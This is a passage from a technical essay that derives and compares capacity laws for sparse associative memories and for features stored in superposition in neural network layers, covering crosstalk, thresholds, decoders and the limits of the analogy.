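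The exponential capacity in Alemi and Abbara's *Exponential Capacity in an Autoencoder Neural Network with a Hidden Layer* (2017) depends on not having to correct errors. Their network passes a balanced pattern through fixed random weights to a hidden layer, and learned weights must reproduce the pattern at the output. Using an approximate version of Gardner's calculation, they found a capacity of roughly 15.7e^(0.92r) patterns per hidden neuron, where r is the number of hidden neurons per input. At r = 1 this is about 39, compared with 2 for a perceptron with random outputs. The autoencoder's task is much easier because each output has to match one of the inputs, and every hidden neuron is slightly correlated with that input. In their preliminary analysis, capacity falls as r grows if the network needs enough margin to tolerate a single flipped input.

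## How many features fit in superposition by the same kind of calculation?

The signal-and-crosstalk calculation for the Hopfield network also works for features in superposition, and is simpler there because a single readout involves no feedback. Suppose a layer with d dimensions has m features, each with its own random direction of length about 1. On a given input, k of the features are active with the value 1, so the activation vector is the sum of their directions. To read a feature, we take the scalar product of the activation vector with that feature's direction and check whether it exceeds a threshold.

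An active feature's reading is the sum of about 1 from its own direction and the overlaps of that direction with the other k − 1 active features. An inactive feature's reading is the sum of k overlaps. The overlap of two random directions has mean zero and variance 1/d, so the overlaps in a reading have a total variance of about k/d. Readings therefore average about 1 for active features and about 0 for inactive ones, with a standard deviation of about √(k/d) in both cases.

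With 1,000 dimensions and 10 active features, the standard deviation is 0.1. A threshold of ½ is five standard deviations from both 0 and 1, and an inactive feature crosses it with probability about 3 in 10 million. Even if the layer has a million features, the readout is correct for all of them on about three inputs in four.

The noise doesn't depend directly on m, the total number of features, because inactive features add nothing to the activation vector. Inactive features matter only because each one could be falsely read as active.

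### The best threshold

The largest of n independent draws from a standard bell curve is about √(2 ln n). The highest reading among the inactive features is therefore about √(k/d)·√(2 ln(m − k)), and the lowest among the active ones is about 1 − √(k/d)·√(2 ln k). A threshold can separate the two groups if the first number is below the second, which requires

d > k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(m − k)))².

Li, Jiang and colleagues proved in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (2026) that this limit is sharp when k and m/k both grow. With any fixed percentage more dimensions, the chance that every feature is right approaches 1, and with any fixed percentage fewer, the expected number of errors grows without bound. The errors grow this way even if each feature's weights and threshold are tailored to its own direction, as long as they don't depend on the other directions.

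The proof does not need to approximate the readings of inactive features as normal. An inactive feature's direction is independent of the activation vector, so if the entries of the directions are normally distributed, the readings of the inactive features are exactly normal and independent of one another, given the length of the activation vector.

If ln k is small compared with ln m, the limit simplifies to d ≈ 2k ln m, or

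m ≈ e^(d/2k).

For a fixed number of active features, the number of features that fit therefore grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But the simplified formula is accurate only for extremely sparse features. With 100 active features out of 100 million, it gives about 3,700 dimensions, while the full formula gives 8,300.

Li and colleagues also simulated recovery with 1,024 active features out of 1,024⁴, or about a trillion. They used the exact law to draw the active readings and the most extreme inactive ones directly, without constructing a trillion directions. With 164,000 dimensions, 4,056 of 4,096 runs recovered every feature correctly. The full formula puts the limit at 128,000 dimensions, somewhat above the transition near 107,000, because √(2 ln n) overestimates the largest of n draws.

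The best threshold is above ½. There are far more inactive features than active ones, so the highest inactive reading strays further from 0 than the lowest active reading does from 1. As the features become sparser, the best threshold moves towards 1, as it did for sparse patterns in a Hopfield network. If we fix it at ½ instead, the inactive features alone set the limit:

√(k/d)·√(2 ln(m − k)) < ½, or d > 8k ln(m − k).

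For very sparse features, a threshold of ½ needs four times the dimension that the best threshold needs. At a given d, the best threshold therefore allows about e^(d/2k) features, while a threshold of ½ allows only the fourth root of that number, e^(d/8k). The loss is smaller when features are less sparse, but it is still large. With 1,000 dimensions and 10 active features, a threshold of ½ allows about 270,000 features by these formulas, and the best threshold, 0.79, allows about 25 trillion.

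The k in the noise must also count everything else in the activation vector. Li and colleagues show that unrelated random content raises the noise but doesn't change the logarithms, which depend only on the features being read. If those features make up a quarter of the active directions, the layer needs four times as many dimensions as it would without the other content.

### Better directions than random ones

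A trained network can choose its feature directions, so we might expect it to do better than random ones. For average crosstalk, there is little room for improvement. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound for m directions of length 1:

Σ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² ≥ m(m − d)/d, summed over all i ≠ j.

The bound follows from the matrix of overlaps, including each direction's overlap of 1 with itself. The diagonal adds up to m, and the matrix has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, so the squares of its entries add up to at least m²/d. Subtracting the squares of the diagonal entries, which add up to m, gives the bound. Dividing by the number of pairs shows that the average squared overlap is at least about 1/d when m is much larger than d, which is already the average for random directions.

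Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, proved a recovery guarantee for fixed directions that are evenly spread and have no large overlaps. The only randomness is in the input, where each feature is active independently with probability p. They used the toy model's readout, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), with a bias that subtracts the average crosstalk and places the threshold halfway between off and on. The crosstalk variance is again at most k/d, where k = pm is now the expected number of active features. If the overlaps are small enough and d is at least about 8k ln(2m/ε), the readout identifies exactly the active features, except with probability ε. The constant of 8 is the same as for random directions with a threshold of ½.

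They also bounded the error in the recovered values. Guaranteeing every value to within δ takes about 1/δ² times as many dimensions, so an accuracy of 0.1 takes about 100 times as many. Superposition is therefore much better suited to features that are on or off than to ones whose exact value matters.

### Typical inputs and every input

So far, the active features have been selected at random, but some selections are much worse than others. In the toy model, for example, five features form a pentagon in two dimensions. *Math for AI safety* shows that when two neighbouring features are active, each reads 1.31 instead of 1, and the three inactive features have negative readings, so the readout classifies all five correctly. But if the two active features are not neighbours, each reads only 0.19 while the inactive feature between them reads 0.62, so no single threshold can separate the active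 features from the inactive ones.

In larger layers, the difference between typical and worst inputs changes how the number of dimensions d depends on k. *Random Superposition*, a set of informal notes by Edmonds (2024), derives both cases. If no overlap is larger than δ, the crosstalk on a random input is around δ√k, because most of the overlaps cancel. On the worst input, the overlaps all have the same sign and add up to δk. To keep the crosstalk below a fixed level on the worst input, d must therefore be proportional to k², rather than to k as for a random input.

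Ivanitskiy and colleagues worked out the worst case exactly for directions whose overlaps are all the same size. One such set has 50 directions in 25 dimensions, with every overlap +1/7 or −1/7. With three active features, the readout is at most 3/7 for an inactive feature and at least 5/7 for an active one, so a threshold can always separate them. With four, both limits are 4/7, so separation is no longer guaranteed, though the paper illustrates an input with six active features that the same directions handle correctly. In general, such sets guarantee correct readout on every input only up to about ½√d active features when the number of directions m is much larger than the dimension d.

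In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) asked how far any linear readout could improve on this. They required one fixed linear map to recover every feature to within ε, on every input with at most k nonzero values, all between −1 and 1. Keeping every overlap below ε/k is enough, since k overlaps then add up to less than ε. For m features, random directions achieve this with about 4k² ln(m)/ε² dimensions. So for a fixed k, the number of features can still grow exponentially with the dimension d.

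They also proved that the k² factor is nearly unavoidable. For a fixed ε, any such map needs at least on the order of (k²/ln k)·ln(m/k) dimensions, even if the vector that reads a feature differs from the direction that stores it. The proof uses the matrix of every readout vector's response to every feature direction. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, but its rank can't exceed d. A low-rank matrix with such a diagonal can't have only small entries elsewhere, so if d is too small, every large enough group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. A theorem from graph theory then shows that some feature receives this much interference from at least 2k others. At least k of those others interfere with the same sign, so activating k such features together produces an error above ε.

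A ReLU doesn't remove this limit. For on/off features with k below √m, Garg and colleagues proved the same lower bound for readouts with a bias and any increasing activation function. Such a function can't change the order of the readings, so if a feature's reading is higher on an input where it is off than on one where it is on, no threshold classifies both inputs correctly.

### Why a linear readout still does badly

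A linear map can read exponentially many features to within ε without a ReLU. This may seem to conflict with the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, which needed a ReLU to keep more features than it had dimensions.

The two results measure error differently. In a layer with 1,000 dimensions, a million features and 10 active at a time, each reading has a noise variance of 0.01, which is small enough to tell whether the feature is active. But each feature is active on only one input in 100,000, so a readout that always outputs zero has an average squared error of 0.00001 per feature. The raw linear readings have 1,000 times that error, nearly all of it from small errors on inactive features.

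A better linear readout can remove nearly all of this excess. According to Shi and colleagues, if the features are uncorrelated with equal variance and their directions are evenly spread, the best linear readout has d/m times the squared error of the raw readings, or a thousandth in this example. But that is hardly better than always answering zero, because no linear readout of such features can explain more than a fraction d/m of their total variance, however sparse they are. This limit is 0.1% in this example and, as found earlier, 50% for two features in one dimension. A threshold or a ReLU with a negative bias has a much lower average squared error, because it sets almost all of the inactive readings to zero while keeping the active ones. The k² law still applies to worst-case inputs, however.

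### Decoders that consider all features at once

The readouts so far treat each feature separately. Sparse optimisation, the method used in compressed sensing, looks for values for all the features together that fit the activation vector. One version, basis pursuit, picks the values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce exactly this vector. With suitable directions, on the order of k ln(m/k) dimensions are enough to exactly recover every input with at most k active features. Treating the features together therefore replaces the k² with k, even for the worst inputs.

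On typical inputs, the advantage can be much smaller. Li and colleagues cite a result showing that basis pursuit recovers typical nonnegative inputs from about 2k ln(m/k) dimensions. When ln k is small compared with ln m, this is close to the 2k ln m dimensions that a simple readout needs with the best threshold. The difference becomes large when more of the features are active.

With a million features and 10 active at a time, the formulas give:

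| Readout | Inputs | Formula | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis pursuit | Typical | 2k ln(m/k) | 230 |
| Best threshold | Typical | k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(m − k)))² | 550 |
| Threshold of ½ | Typical | 8k ln(m − k) | 1,100 |
| Threshold of ½ | Every input | 16k² ln m is enough | 22,000 |

The first three are limiting formulas and are only rough at k = 10. Even so, a layer that "can hold a million features" could have 230 dimensions or 22,000.

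Templeton and colleagues estimated about 12 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, with 300 active at a time. By the same formulas, reading all of them correctly on a typical input would take about 25,000 dimensions with the best threshold and 6,400 with basis pursuit. Language models have thousands of dimensions per layer, so a simple threshold readout of random directions would probably make some errors at these counts. The comparison is loose, because the counts are estimates and real features have graded values. Basis pursuit also takes many steps of computation, whereas the next layer of a network has only one linear map and one nonlinearity to read a feature.

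### Seven meanings of capacity

Some apparent disagreements about how much a layer can hold come from the word "capacity". Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that appear in these discussions, and only some of them count features:

| Quantity | What it measures | Does it count features? |
|---|---|---|
| Overcompleteness ratio, m/d | Feature directions per dimension | Yes, but whether or not they can be recovered |
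| Feature capacity | The share of a dimension that one feature has to itself | No |
| Welch bound | The smallest possible value of the largest overlap | No |
| Linear-access width | Dimensions needed for one linear map to read every sparse input | Yes, when solved for m |
| Sparse-recovery width | Dimensions needed for sparse optimisation | Yes, when solved for m |
| Information-theoretic capacity | Distinguishable activation vectors at a given precision | No, it counts messages |
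| Computational capacity | Resources needed to compute a family of functions | No |

The name "feature capacity" is especially misleading. For feature i, it is |Wᵢ|⁴ divided by the sum of (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² over all j, including i itself. It equals 1 if Wᵢ is perpendicular to all the other directions, and 2/5 for each feature in the pentagon. The values add up to at most d however many features there are, so they measure how the features share the dimensions, not how many features a readout can recover.

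The information-theoretic capacity depends on numerical precision. With unlimited precision, a single number could encode any finite input. Li and colleagues describe a less extreme code that needs only 2k numbers to encode k active features, however many features there are in total. They number the features from 1 to m and multiply together the factors (y − l)² for all active features l. The resulting polynomial is zero at each active feature's number and at least 1 at all the others. Its 2k coefficients therefore identify the active features, and a linear readout with a threshold can check any one of them. But with 10 active features out of a million, the coefficients can be as large as 10¹²⁰. A layer with realistic precision couldn't store such numbers, and even a tiny relative error would ruin the readout. The limit of 2k ln m therefore applies to simple readouts of random directions,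 not to every possible encoding.

The closest counterpart to the load of an associative memory is Shi and colleagues' own measure, the packing degree, though none of the seven quantities corresponds to the load exactly. The packing degree is the largest number of overlapping features that a given type of readout can recover to a given accuracy, divided by the number of dimensions. For two sufficiently sparse features in one dimension, it is 2 with a ReLU. With a linear readout, it is 0 if each feature must have more than half of its variance explained.

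## Where do the two sets of laws coincide?

In both systems, we test whether an item is on by comparing a reading with a threshold. The reading is about 1 if the item is on and about 0 if it is off, plus a crosstalk error with a roughly bell-shaped distribution. For sparse patterns stored with the rule of Tsodyks and Feigel'man, the crosstalk has a variance of fP/N. For features with random directions, the variance is k/d, or pm/d. Replacing features with patterns, dimensions with neurons and p with f turns pm/d into fP/N. The load P/N then corresponds to m/d, the number of features per dimension.

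The capacity law carries over as well. If false activations again only have to be rarer than true ones, the same steps as for sparse patterns show that m/d must be below θ²/(2p ln(1/p)), where θ is the threshold. With a threshold close to 1, the limit is

m/d = 1/(2p ln(1/p)), or equivalently d = 2k ln(m/k).

This is the same formula as the memory's 1/(2f ln(1/f)), with different symbols. The match comes from combining the two derivations and is not a published result, so it needs checking. One check is to ask why the formulas should agree, and another is to calculate the actual error rates in a specific case.

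### A neuron's weights as an activation vector

A Hebbian rule builds the weights into a neuron by adding up the stored patterns, each multiplied by that neuron's own value in the pattern. In the six-neuron example from the beginning, neuron 3 is on in pattern A and off in pattern B, so its incoming weights are

A − B = (0, 0, +2, −2, 0, 0).

The third entry doesn't count, because no neuron connects to itself. The other entries are the weights found earlier, which are −2 from neuron 4 and zero from the rest.

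A layer in superposition builds its activation vector in the same way, by adding up feature directions, each multiplied by the feature's value. The weights into a neuron are therefore an activation vector whose feature directions are the stored patterns. During recall, the neuron takes the dot product of its weights and the current pattern, which is the same projection used to read a feature. Testing whether a feature is active on an input corresponds to testing whether the neuron belongs to the pattern.

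Under the sparse rule, the multiplier is nearly 1 for patterns that contain the neuron and nearly 0 for all others. So the fP patterns in which one neuron takes part correspond to the k features active on one input. The full weight matrix contains N of these vectors, one per neuron:

| Associative memory | Superposition |
|---|---|
| A stored pattern | A feature and its direction |
| The weights into one neuron | The activation vector on one input |
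| The patterns that contain the neuron | The features active on the input |
| The whole weight matrix | The activation vectors for N inputs |

The coding level f has two roles in a memory. It is the fraction of patterns that contain a given neuron, which determines how many patterns disturb the reading, and only this role corresponds to p. It is also the fraction of neurons active in each pattern, which describes the stored vectors, but this role cancels out of the ratio of signal to crosstalk. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, by Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, reports the same cancellation for sums of random vectors. Setting many of the vectors' entries to zero didn't affect how accurately they could be read, as long as some entries stayed nonzero. Features that are rarely active therefore don't need directions whose entries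 are mostly zero.

The error criteria also have to be translated. Recalling one pattern exactly means getting all N neurons right, which corresponds to reading one feature correctly on N inputs. Reading every feature correctly on one input corresponds to getting one neuron right in all P patterns. Some older work on memory already used this second criterion. According to Dubreuil and colleagues, the studies behind the Willshaw network's 0.69 bits per synapse counted a single output neuron's errors over all the patterns.

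A Hopfield network also has feedback, which a single feature readout lacks. But feedback has little effect when patterns are very sparse, and in Feng and Brunel's equations the effect goes to zero in the sparse limit.

### Ten thousand features, a hundred active

Suppose a layer represents 10,000 features, of which 100 are active on each input, so that p = 0.01. The limiting law gives 2 × 100 × ln 100, or about 920 dimensions. The crosstalk then has a standard deviation of √(100/920) = 0.33.

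A threshold of 1 misses half of the active features, because their readings are centred on 1. False activations are less of a problem, since the bell curve gives only 12 of them, while the exponential estimate in the derivation would allow about 100. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 finds 78 of the 100 active features but raises the number of false activations to 113.

The corrected law for sparse memories, which accounts for the threshold, does much better. At f = 0.01 it puts the best threshold at 0.61, which raises the required number of dimensions to 920/0.61², or about 2,500. The standard deviation is now 0.2, so the readout misses an active feature only if it falls 1.95 standard deviations short, and counts an inactive one only if it exceeds zero by 3.05 standard deviations. On average the readout misses between two and three active features and adds 11 false ones, about one for every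 nine that are active.

The layer needs about 5,400 dimensions to have no errors, according to Li and colleagues' formula for the best threshold. At that size, the bell curve still gives an average of 0.2 errors per input, so about four inputs in five have no errors.

| Dimensions | Threshold | Active features missed | False activations | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 920 | 1 | 50 | 12 | 0.34 |
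| 920 | 0.75 | 22 | 113 | 0.43 |
| 2,500 | 0.61 | 2.6 | 11 | 0.29 |
| 5,400 | 0.59 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 |

The last column is the information that the thresholded readings provide about which features are active, after allowing for the errors.

The same arithmetic applies to a memory of 2,500 neurons that stores 10,000 patterns with 25 active neurons each. Its crosstalk variance is 0.01 × 10,000/2,500 = 0.04, so the standard deviation is again 0.2. If the network starts in a stored pattern and the threshold is 0.61 above the typical input of an inactive neuron, one update wrongly turns off 0.6 active neurons and turns on about 3 inactive ones on average. These error proportions match those for the features, but feedback then adds further errors in the memory.

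The correspondence holds, but at this sparsity the limiting law is too low by a factor of nearly 3 if a few errors are acceptable and by a factor of 6 if none are.

### Better vectors and graded values

In a memory, Gardner's bound limits how many patterns a neuron can handle with the best possible weights. Those weights correspond to an activation vector, so the bound also limits how many features can be read correctly from the best possible activation vector, assuming the readout directions are random and the threshold can be set for each input.

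At p = 0.01 the bound is 19 features per dimension, so in principle about 520 dimensions are enough for 10,000 features. A plain sum of feature directions needs ten times as many for error-free reading. To reach the bound, the layer would have to tailor each activation vector to the set of active features, as a perceptron's learning rule adjusts its weights to the patterns it must classify. The toy model adds up fixed directions, which corresponds to the simpler Hebbian rule.

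In the very sparse limit, the bound also becomes d = 2k ln(m/k), as does the requirement for basis pursuit, which keeps the plain sum but uses a more elaborate decoder. A simple threshold readout therefore reaches the same limiting formula as both methods, but only by allowing some errors, whereas they make none.

The same combination of terms appears if features have graded values and the criterion is squared error. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, analysed the toy model for large numbers of equally important features. They treated the crosstalk as a bell curve with a variance proportional to k/d. If the active features' values have variance σ² and every feature is represented, the average squared error per feature in the sparse limit is about

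pσ² · 2k ln(m/k)/d.

The logarithm again comes from the threshold. The bias must be about √(2 ln(1/p)) standard deviations above zero to keep false activations rare, and subtracting it distorts the values of the active features. Rescaling the output corrects the distortion on average, but an error proportional to σ² remains. If we extrapolate the formula down to d = 2k ln(m/k), the squared error of an active feature equals σ², the same error a readout would have if it only detected that the feature was active and output its average value.

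Leaving a feature out also adds a loss, which doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. Guo and colleagues compared the two losses and concluded that representing every feature becomes worthwhile once d is of order k ln(m/k). The constant factor depends on how the values are distributed, so only the form of the law is the same as in the on/off case.

### Bits per dimension

An input with m independent features contains m·H(p) bits of information about which ones are active. At the limiting capacity, this is 1/(2 ln 2), or 0.72, bits per dimension for each input. A sparse memory has the same limit per synapse. The units correspond because a weight matrix with N² synapses consists of N activation vectors with N entries each. However, a dimension has new information on every input, while a synapse keeps its information.

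At p = 0.01, the actual figures are well below the limit, and a less accurate readout gives more information per dimension than the most accurate one. In the worked case, the readout with 113 false activations gives 0.43 bits per dimension, while the nearly perfect one gives 0.15. Its errors make each reading less reliable, but its layer has only a sixth as many dimensions.

This helps explain a different figure from Frady and colleagues, who found a maximum of about 0.5 bits per neuron for sums of random vectors. Their network stores a sequence of M symbols from an alphabet of D. Each symbol has a random vector with N entries. The network transforms each vector according to the symbol's position and adds the results. To read a position, it undoes the transformation and picks the symbol whose vector matches best. The signal-to-noise ratio is √(N/M), the same as for M active features in N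 dimensions.

Reading a position is easier than reading independent features in one respect, because exactly one symbol is present. The network only has to find the largest of D readings and needs no threshold. Frady and colleagues also looked for the sequence length that gives the most information, regardless of how many symbols are retrieved incorrectly. With 27 symbols, the maximum was nearly 0.4 bits per neuron, in a range where errors are common. An older estimate, which assumed almost error-free retrieval, gave only 0.11 to 0.15 bits per neuron. With very large alphabets, the maximum rose to slightly over 0.5.

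These results are compatible with a limit of 0.72 bits per neuron. The correct symbol has the best match if √(N/M) is larger than the highest of the D − 1 wrong readings, which is about √(2 ln D). A sequence that contains M log₂ D bits therefore requires N = 2M ln D neurons, and the ratio of bits to neurons is again 1/(2 ln 2). But this limit applies to an infinite alphabet, and capacity approaches it slowly as D grows, as it does in sparse memories. Frady and colleagues also trained the vectors used for storing and reading, but accuracy rose only to the level of random vectors, so the gap to the limit remained.

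The figure of 0.72 bits per dimension is a limit on simple readouts, and better decoders can extract more from the same vectors. *Efficient Decoding of Compositional Structure in Holistic Representations* (Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues, 2023) compared ten ways of reading such sums, mostly with 500 dimensions. Some decoders first identify the symbols that can be read with the most certainty, subtract their vectors from the sum to reduce the crosstalk, and then read the rest. Others fit all positions at once with methods from compressed sensing. A combination of the two reached 1.40 bits per dimension with a small alphabet and 1.26 with a larger one, for which the previous record was 0.60.

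### Exponentially many items

In both fields, the number of items can also grow exponentially. The terms correspond more directly for dense associative memories. In Krotov and Hopfield's version, which has one hidden neuron per pattern, the state of the visible neurons corresponds to the activation vector. Each hidden neuron projects this state onto one pattern, just as a readout does with a feature. The network recalls one pattern at a time, which corresponds to a single active feature (k = 1).

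The exponents agree when k = 1. For patterns with normally distributed entries, Lucibello and Mézard found that a network with an exponential energy can recall a typical pattern if it stores fewer than e^(N/2) patterns. The law for very sparse features, m ≈ e^(d/2k), then gives e^(d/2). Both results come from comparing a signal of 1 with the largest of many random overlaps, which is about √(2 ln(m)/d) for m features.

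Each additional active feature adds crosstalk, so the exponent is inversely proportional to k. In 1,000 dimensions, the formula gives e^500 features if only one is active at a time, compared with the 25 trillion found earlier for ten active features.

In both cases, every item needs its own stored vector. For a feature, this vector consists of d readout weights, so reading 25 trillion features from 1,000 dimensions would take 25 quadrillion weights. The exponential laws describe how many vectors can be told apart, but they don't include the storage those vectors need.

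An ordinary memory with pairwise weights can't reach this regime because f can't be arbitrarily small, even though its capacity law has the same form as the one for features. Keeping k fixed would mean that each neuron takes part in only k patterns. N neurons would then have kN memberships in total, so with more than kN patterns, the average pattern would have less than one active neuron. Löwe and Vermet make a related point about their random patterns: if the average number of active neurons doesn't grow with the network, a given pattern may well have none.

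Their patterns have about ln N active neurons, close to the sparsest that this allows. At capacity, each neuron is then in about N/(2 ln N) of them. In terms of features, a layer with 1,000 dimensions would represent about 10,500 features with 72 active at a time. A layer can have far fewer active features than that, because nothing ties p to the number of dimensions. (These figures are rough, because the bell curve is inaccurate for the memory at this sparsity.)

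### The matched laws

| Quantity | Associative memory | Features | Assumptions | Error criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosstalk variance | fP/N | pm/d | Random patterns or directions | None |
| Items per neuron or dimension | 1/(2f ln(1/f)) | 1/(2p ln(1/p)) | f or p close to zero, threshold close to 1 | False activations rarer than true ones |
| The same at f or p = 0.01 | 4.0 | 4.0 | Threshold of 0.61 | A few per cent missed, about one false activation per nine active |
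| Neurons or dimensions needed for no errors | fP(√(2 ln fP) + √(2 ln(P − fP)))² | k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(m − k)))² | Hebbian weights, or a sum of directions | One neuron right in every pattern, or every feature right on a typical input |
| Upper bound at f or p = 0.01 | 19 patterns per neuron | 19 features per dimension | Best weights or activation vector, adjustable threshold | No errors |
| Information in the sparse limit | 0.72 bits per synapse | 0.72 bits per dimension on each input | As in the second row | As in the second row |
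| Exponential regime | e^(N/2) | e^(d/2k) | Exponential energy and one pattern recalled at a time, or k fixed | A typical pattern recalled, or every feature right on a typical input |

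## What does the analogy leave out?

The matched laws describe random patterns, random directions and items of equal strength, read once with a threshold. Actual memories and trained layers differ from this picture, and from each other, in seven ways:

| Associative memory | Layer in superposition | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls one pattern at a time | Has many features active at once | Changes the scaling |
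| Few neurons per pattern | Few features per input | Changes the rate of rare errors |
| Gardner's bound counts labelled examples | A readout faces every combination of features | The bound does not count features |
| Updates its state repeatedly | Usually gets one reading | A constant for typical inputs, the scaling for the worst ones |
| Patterns are given and random | Training chooses the directions | Mostly a constant |
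| Patterns are equally strong and unrelated | Features vary in strength and occur together | A constant for strength, but correlation can change the scaling |
| Fails suddenly | Gets worse gradually | Depends on the error criterion |

### One pattern or many features

A Hopfield network recalls one pattern at a time because each neuron can have only one value. If we try to hold three balanced patterns at once by giving each neuron their majority value, the state agrees with each pattern at only three quarters of the neurons, so each overlap is ½. A layer doesn't have this problem because its dimensions take real values, so it can add the directions of all the active features.

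That is why the exponential laws agreed only when one feature was active. With k active features, the number of items falls from e^(d/2) to e^(d/(2k)).

Some associative memories can recall several patterns at once. *Multitasking associative networks* (Agliari, Barra and colleagues, 2011) achieved this by leaving part of each pattern blank. Each entry is +1, −1 or 0, where 0 leaves that neuron's state unspecified. In an eight-neuron example from *Hierarchical neural networks perform both serial and parallel processing* (2014), one pattern has +1 at the first four neurons and blanks at the rest, and the other has blanks at the first four and −1 at the rest. Recalling the first pattern leaves the last four neurons free to match the second.

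With random patterns, the free neurons run out quickly. If a fraction b of each pattern is blank, the first pattern fixes a fraction 1 − b of the neurons, the second fixes the same fraction of the remaining neurons, and so on, so the k-th pattern has an overlap of b^(k−1)(1 − b). With 1,000 neurons and b = 0.4, the first pattern fixes 600 neurons, the second 240, the third 96 and the seventh only two or three. The number of patterns recalled in this way grows only as the logarithm of the number of neurons, N.

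The later patterns are also recalled with errors. The second has 600 non-blank entries, but 360 of them fall on neurons fixed by the first pattern, and only half of these match by chance, so 420 of the 600 are correct. With many patterns, the arrangement is stable only if b is below about one half. Above that, the combined input from the other patterns can outweigh the first pattern's at some neurons, and the network settles into a mixture in which no pattern is exact.

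A network can again recall nearly all its patterns when almost every entry is blank. Agliari, Annibale and colleagues (2013), in *Immune networks*, showed that it can then recall all of them at once, even if their number grows as N raised to a power below 1. Albanese, Alessandrelli and colleagues (2026), in *Serial vs parallel recall in the Blume-Every-Griffiths neural networks*, studied networks whose neurons can also be 0, and found that the overlaps form a hierarchy when patterns are moderately blank, while many patterns come back equally strongly when they are extremely blank.

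The number of patterns can even be proportional to N. *Retrieving Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Immune Networks* (Agliari, Annibale and colleagues, 2013) studies patterns with an average of c non-blank entries, however large the network. If there are α patterns per neuron, each neuron belongs to about αc patterns, so each pattern shares neurons with about c × αc = αc² others. If this number is below 1, chains of overlapping patterns soon end, the network splits into small separate groups, and the crosstalk vanishes.

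But that condition leaves very little overlap. With c = 3, a network of 1,000 neurons can hold at most 111 patterns, with about 333 non-blank entries in total, so most neurons belong to no pattern. This is closer to giving each feature its own neurons than to superposition. We would also expect this from the feature laws, since a layer whose features can all be active at once has no sparsity to exploit.

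A closer counterpart to superposition is a network that recalls a moderate number of its many patterns at once. Tubiana and Monasson (2016), in *Emergence of Compositional Representations in Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, studied such a network. A restricted Boltzmann machine has a visible layer for the data, a hidden layer for features, and connections only between the layers. If the hidden units are linear, it is a Hopfield network whose patterns are the hidden units' weights. Tubiana and Monasson instead used ReLU hidden units with a threshold, and trained a network with 784 visible and 400 hidden units on handwritten digits. When it generated a digit, about 240 hidden units were silent and about 20 were strongly active. Each strongly active unit contributed something like a pen stroke.

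They called this the compositional phase and reproduced it in a theory with random weights, where the threshold plays the same role as the negative bias in the toy model. If the input to an irrelevant hidden unit is normally distributed and the threshold is x standard deviations above the mean, the crosstalk from such units contains the factor ⟨[u − x]₊²⟩, where u is the input's distance from its mean in standard deviations. This factor also appeared in Gardner's calculation. It is 1 for linear units. For a ReLU it is ½ at x = 0, 0.006 at x = 2 and 0.0002 at x = 3. Raising the threshold lets the network have as many hidden units per visible unit as we like, with several still strongly active.

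The threshold matters a great deal in practice. In Tubiana and Monasson's trained network, about a tenth of the weights were effectively nonzero. They estimate that at that sparsity, the earlier theory of parallel recall with linear units would allow about 0.0002 hidden units per visible unit, while their network had 0.5. The match with superposition is still incomplete, because the number of strongly active units in their theory is inversely proportional to the fraction of nonzero weights, whereas a layer in superposition can have many features active even if every direction uses every neuron.

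### Where the sparsity is

In a sparse memory, each pattern uses few neurons, whereas in superposition, each input uses few features, and each feature's direction is usually spread over all the neurons. The number of nonzero entries in a vector cancels out of the crosstalk variance, but it affects how often large errors occur.

In a layer with 1,000 dimensions and 10 active features, if the feature directions are spread across many neurons, an inactive feature's reading exceeds ½ with probability about 3 in 10 million. Suppose instead that each direction has only 10 nonzero entries, each +1/√10 or −1/√10. Two directions that share one of these neurons then overlap by +0.1 or −0.1, and most pairs share none. The variance of the reading is still 0.01, but the reading now exceeds ½ when positive overlaps outnumber negative ones by at least six, which has probability about 8 in a million. With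 a million features, that means about eight false activations per input instead of 0.3.

This effect fades as the number of dimensions per active feature grows, if a fixed fraction of the entries is nonzero. Li and colleagues proved a result of this kind for units that detect whether two given features are both active. The leading exponent of the error rate is the same for a wide range of entry distributions. It is not yet known whether their exact threshold for zero errors is equally general.

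As noted earlier, a memory also can't be arbitrarily sparse, because every pattern needs some active neurons.

### Examples are not features

Gardner's bound of 2 is the maximum number of examples per weight that a single unit can classify in the standard form of the problem set out by Xu and colleagues, where each random input has a label chosen by a coin toss. The bound is easy to misread as two features per dimension.

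Gardner's bound applies to examples with random labels, whereas a feature readout's labels follow a rule. Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions and 1,000 on/off features with perpendicular directions. Each feature's readout is correct on all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, although Gardner's bound for a unit with 1,000 weights is 2,000 examples. This is possible because the inputs are all sums of the same 1,000 directions, and the label depends on whether one particular direction is in the sum. A unit that responds correctly to each direction separately therefore responds correctly to every sum.

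The same is true in superposition, except that crosstalk makes some of the sums wrong. With 100 active features out of 10,000, there are about 10²⁴² possible inputs. In a layer with 5,400 dimensions, simple readouts are all correct for about four fifths of these inputs. Gardner's bound for one readout would be 10,800 random binary labels, which gives no information about the inputs or the features.

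The bound limits the number of features when applied to the activation vector, as in the last section, but only if the readout directions are random. For 10,000 features with 100 active, it requires about 520 dimensions. The polynomial code described earlier needs only 200, though at an impossible precision, because its readout directions are also chosen rather than random.

Cover's older counting argument survives the move to features better. The m readouts, each with its own threshold, correspond to m hyperplanes that cut the activation space into regions. In d dimensions there are at most

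"m choose 0" + "m choose 1" + … + "m choose d"

regions. Every set of k active features needs its own region, since the readouts have to give a different answer for each set. So this sum must be at least "m choose k", which for sparse features means that d must be at least k. In the example that is 100 dimensions, within a factor of two of the polynomial code. The argument needs no assumptions about how the layer encodes its features, but it also makes no allowance for noise.

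### Repeated updates

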